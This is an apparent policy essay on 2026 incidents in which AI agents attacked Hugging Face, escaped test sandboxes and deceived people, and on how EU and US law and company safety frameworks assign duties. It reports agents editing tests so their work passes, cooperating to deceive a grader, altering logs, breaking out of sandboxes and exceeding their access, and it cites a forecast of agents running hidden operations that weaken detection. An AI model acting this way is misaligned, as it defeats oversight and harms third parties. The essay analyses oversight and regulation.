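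*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, although it redacted nothing. Anthropic has since given METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). Wider access should help METR find causes that a company would rather not discuss, but it also gives METR more to lose if its relationship with Anthropic worsens.

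Advocates and commentators have interests too. People who want slower development benefit when the evidence points to the model, and security companies benefit when it points to the controls they sell. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied, and disclosed that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reported that after an open letter called for coordination on the pace of AI development, a conspiracy theory held that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind it. Such interests don't make an explanation wrong, but they are a good reason to ask for the logs and replays.

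### Slower development or ordinary security?

Those who want to slow development argue that defences are falling behind. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, compares the attack with typical cheating from six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its work would pass. In July, more than 1,000 agents cooperated on long projects to deceive a grader. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. On this view, developers should fix the models' motives before the models have that ability.

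Anthropic also wants more time for research, because nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably predict a model's conduct in real use. It supports a slowdown that companies coordinate and outsiders can verify. Coordination matters because a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment in February to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them.

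Many security specialists draw the more familiar lesson that organisations need better operational controls and closer management of accounts and logins, as Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) agrees that AI is making real advances in offensive security but urges his colleagues to keep the attack in perspective.

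Much about the incidents supports this position. The agents relied on shared logins, credentials that people had exposed and connections nobody had checked. One reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on a machine with no connection to the internet or other machines. AISI still calls standard cyber hygiene the most effective response. Good security also protects against human attackers and against models from companies that would ignore a slowdown.

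But ordinary security has limits. An agent can be tested on a sealed machine, but it needs access to real systems to do useful work. OpenAI's agents also exploited unknown flaws, which nobody could have patched in advance, although better isolation might have contained the damage. AISI warned that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

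Both sides can support closing open routes now. They disagree about whether defences can keep up, and the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment the company had tested. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found models exploiting misconfigurations, but none that had broken through its sandbox boundary to reach outside resources. Cotra's forecast also depends on models' motives continuing to worsen, and Mythos 5.1's clean record in Anthropic's sandbox simulations is some evidence that motives can improve as capability grows.

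For the retailer, ordinary security is probably enough, because its agents need few permissions and it can restore a database from a backup. A developer testing its strongest model has less reason to trust ordinary security, since it may be the first to discover what that model can do. It could check whether its defences are keeping up with its models by giving each new model the same time and tools to try to escape from the latest version of its sandbox. If the escape rate kept rising despite repairs to the sandbox, the developer would have a strong reason to delay the next model.

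## How do laws and company safety frameworks treat capability and affordances?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI chose their fixes themselves, but laws and companies' published safety policies also create duties. Each duty has a trigger, such as the release of a model, a dangerous level of ability or an incident. The retailer installed a new model on a Monday and widened its agent's access on the Wednesday. Nobody had legal duties before the Wednesday change, though the model's vendor had some before the Monday change if the model was among the most advanced.

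### How the EU's Code sorts the sources of risk

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as large cyberattacks and loss of human control. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. The Code lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately as possible sources of these risks.

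The 14 capabilities include hacking, long-range planning and using tools. The ten propensities include colluding with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or other people's legal interests. Access to tools and computing power is on the third list, so the Code separates the ability to use a tool from having access to one.

The Code sorts later items less neatly. It lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, although an agent may be unreliable because it lacks the capability to do its task. The third list mixes affordances with the level of human oversight, the number of users and the motives of possible attackers. The glossary also counts the same model with different tools as different versions. In a report that follows the Code's terms, "a new version of the model" could therefore mean only that someone connected the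 existing model to a database, without retraining it.

### What triggers a new assessment

A model comes under these rules mainly because of its capabilities. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the Code's chairs wrote that they had assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the tools the model can access. Affordances can therefore help bring a model under the rules, but a weak model will normally stay outside them even if its account gives it dangerous access.

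Once a model is covered, affordances matter more. Signatories have to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by the model's affordances or by the computing power it may use when it runs. They also have to update their safety report and repeat the full risk assessment if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of changes that could undermine that case include "access to additional tools", a larger reasoning budget and new integrations into AI systems (which would cover a new scaffold). A developer that deliberately makes such a change has to finish the new assessment before selling the result.

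The change has to be "material", and the developer decides whether it is. The developer must also set risk levels in advance and define them in terms of capabilities. These levels "may additionally incorporate" propensities, risk estimates or other measures, but this part of the Code doesn't mention affordances. A developer can therefore comply by reassessing a model when it gets internet access and then rating it on a scale that measures only capabilities.

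### The vendor has the duties and the retailer has the account

The AI Act distinguishes a *provider*, which develops a model or system and puts it on the market, from a *deployer*, which uses a system in its work. The model's provider has the duties on systemic risk. Deployers have duties mainly when they use AI for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring or assessing credit. The duties for high-risk uses don't apply yet, but they will require deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign someone to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. An agent that tidies customer records would probably not be high-risk.

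So if the vendor adds a tool, it has to reassess the model. But it may never learn that the retailer's administrator changed the account on Wednesday, and the administrator has no duty under the Act to assess anything.

A company can become a provider by modifying someone else's model. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Adding a scaffold involves no training, so a company that greatly improves a model's results with a better scaffold doesn't become its provider.

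### What counts as a reportable incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require developers of the largest models to report incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, their definitions of an incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. The definitions also cover a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. A federal draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have dropped both the harm requirement and the deception category.

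| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Broadly as in California |
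| Who must report | The model's developer | The model's developer | The model's developer |
| First deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Explanation of the cause | Root-cause analysis | Short description, and whether internal use was involved | Short description |
| Permissions and scaffold | Not named | Not required | Not required |

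The Code comes closest to requiring the evidence an investigator needs. Its root-cause analysis must cover the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, "including the inputs used" and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. Permissions and scaffold could count as contributing factors, but a developer could also write a report that appears to comply by discussing prompts and filters without mentioning the administrator's account. The Code also doesn't require a replay or a comparison with another model.

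The first report on a breach can omit the root-cause analysis. That can follow in updates, which are due at least every four weeks, or in a final report up to 60 days after the incident is "resolved", meaning the developer has adopted corrective measures. A company can therefore choose its fix well before it has to explain the cause. However, the Code tells signatories to collect information before anything goes wrong, because records may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented", and to keep it for at least five years.

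### Applying the reporting rules to the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which requires an initial report within five days. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, so its report would have been due by about 25 July. Anthropic's three July cases also involved break-ins, and the deadline would run from the day Anthropic learned that its models were responsible.

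In AISI's case, the agent's most serious attack failed. Under the Code, a developer may have to update its safety report after a "near miss", a situation that could have become a serious incident. Here, that duty would fall on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were involved, although AISI provided the internet connection and wrote the instructions. AISI does not develop such models and falls outside the Code.

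Most of these events probably weren't reportable under SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage near the law's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. The remaining possible ground is deception, but the law covers only deception of the model's own developer, and AISI's agent deceived a software maintainer. OpenAI's agents came closer, because they planned to deceive a grader and altered some logs. The law excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion may not apply because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Even so, a grader that checks benchmark answers may not count as one of the developer's controls, and the deception would also have to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

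A developer that reported only what California requires could therefore have left most of the summer's events unreported. The public knows about them mainly because Hugging Face, the two developers and AISI chose to publish.

### Company frameworks

The EU Code and the state laws rely heavily on documents that companies write. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, an approach that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus. The triggers in those frameworks therefore have some legal force.

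| Framework | Threshold | What follows | New tools or scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | New evaluation if a significant change makes earlier reports no longer applicable |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) | Capability thresholds, each with a required level of protection | Stronger security and limits on deployment | New evaluation after six months of accumulated improvements |
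| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | "Critical capability levels" | Stronger security and a safety review before external launch | Testers add scaffolding in advance, to cover systems people are likely to build |

All three impose their main duties once a model reaches a capability threshold, but they treat its set-up differently. OpenAI's trigger covers the set-up most directly, since a major new feature can require a new evaluation even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI also defines its Critical level for hacking by what a "tool-augmented model" can do, so testing a model without tools doesn't test for that level.

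Anthropic's 2024 policy used elapsed time to estimate how much prompts and scaffolds had improved, because the company had no good way to measure this directly. That works for gradual improvements but works badly for a sudden change such as a much larger token budget, which an operator can make in a minute. Anthropic's February 2026 revision relies more on regular risk reports, which assess models together with their safeguards.

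Google DeepMind tries to anticipate how customers will set up its models. If its testers use a scaffold as good as any that customers will build, a customer's scaffold shouldn't reveal much that the testers missed. But the testers have to guess what customers will connect to the model a year later.

A capability threshold can also miss a difference in propensity. If IM1 and GPT-5.6 Sol were about equally skilled at hacking, the threshold would have treated them alike, and a duty triggered by an increase in capability might not have applied to IM1, even though IM1 drove most of the attack. Conversely, such a duty could apply to Mythos 5.1 because it is more capable than Mythos 5, even though it did less harm in Anthropic's simulations.

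Many of the required safeguards also start too late to cover testing. They apply only when a company wants to release a model, but the company usually learns that the model has crossed a hacking threshold by testing it before then. These tests run the strongest unreleased models with the classifiers off. OpenAI's Critical level and Google DeepMind's 2025 extension of its reviews to some large internal deployments narrow this gap, but the incidents happened during the tests used to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

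### The Commission's inquiries

On 9 October, the AI Act's panel of independent experts held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the panel that the first formal requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the requests cover security, external evaluation, monitoring, and whether models run in environments they can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, judged the documents insufficient.

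Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies. It wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they affected EU-based organisations. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

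The Act's exemption for research determines whether it applies. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both companies were running tests. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

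The real-world exception may not help the Commission much, because it covers planned, temporary tests outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval, in which a company gathers data on how its system performs. An agent that breaks out of a closed test reaches the real world without anyone having arranged such a test.

A stronger argument is that the exemption ends when a model goes on the market. On that reading, the exemption fits IM1, which OpenAI never released, much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's July statement contrasted with a "pre-release" model. The Act might therefore apply to only part of the attack. For Anthropic's cases, whether the Act applies could depend on whether each model was already on the market on the day of the run.

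The Commission can also point to the Code, whose signatories accept that they should assess risks during development, before a model reaches the market. But a voluntary code can't extend the law behind it. The timing could also be disputed. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that developers' obligations began in 2025, but the power to investigate and fine began on 2 August 2026. The attack on Hugging Face ended about three weeks before that power took effect.

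If the lawyers are right, a developer has fewer duties under the Act during its riskiest work than when it sells a filtered product. That would be a good reason to amend the exemption, but it doesn't show that the Commission reads the current text correctly.

### The American proposals

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal bills on advanced AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

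Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Because release triggers the requirement, it would not have applied to IM1. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, from July, would roughly have left models to federal regulation and their uses to the states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that federal rules would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, while states would generally have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI.

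The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, comes closest to covering the situation in which the incidents arose. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal as well as external deployment, and the regulator could also require developers to maintain a given level of human oversight. But a hacking evaluation may happen before any deployment, so the draft would need to define "internal deployment" broadly, or address evaluations separately, to cover the ExploitGym runs. Requiring more models to be tested earlier could also create more opportunities for this kind of accident unless the law set rules for isolating the tests.

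The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would give OpenAI a clear reason to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. In AISI's case, it could make Anthropic pay for an attack that depended on AISI's connection and instructions, unless the final text let developers share liability with whoever supplied the access.

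Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Meanwhile, a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Developers are also trying to influence the rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

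### Should rules attach to the model or to the deployment?

The best argument for regulating the model is that very few companies build the strongest models, while a great many use them. A regulator can inspect 15 developers closely. Only the developer can examine or change a model's training, and any bad behaviour it produces reaches every customer at once. Mythos 5 took harmful actions in environments set up by two organisations, and only Anthropic could have retrained it.

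Supporters of rules on deployment reply that the same model can be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another, and that only the operator knows what its agent can access. The essay *AI safety analyse affordances* recommends examining the channels through which AI acts on the world, such as code and tools. An operator can restrict those channels without knowing whether a future attack would come from a harmful tendency in the model, a mistake or a malicious user.

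Some American law already applies to what someone's agent did, whether in a test or a product. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists a platform's terms and laws against unauthorised computer access among the rules that might apply to the incidents. But computer access laws often require intent, and an agent's belief about whether its target was real doesn't settle what its operator intended.

Rules of either kind can miss harm that comes from combining a new model with wider access. Suppose a regulator accepts an agent that wrongly deletes data in up to 3% of runs. The vendor tests its new model with the narrow account, finds the same 0.5% rate as before and gets approval. The retailer tests the wide account with the old model, finds a 2% rate and also passes. When the new model uses the wide account, it wrongly deletes data in 12% of runs.

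A rule could close this gap by requiring a test of the model and its access together whenever either changes. But if a vendor upgrades its model twice a year and each of its 200 customers changes its agent's access three times a year, the rule would require 1,000 tests a year, and few vendors would do them carefully.

A less burdensome rule would have the vendor test each model at several levels of access and state the widest access that passed, like the maximum dose on a medicine. The vendor would approve the retailer's new model only for the narrow account. The engineers could install it on Monday without further work, but the administrator would need a new test before Wednesday's change. The vendor would have to run the most dangerous tests itself, giving capable models wide access, so the rule would also need to set standards for isolating and monitoring those tests.
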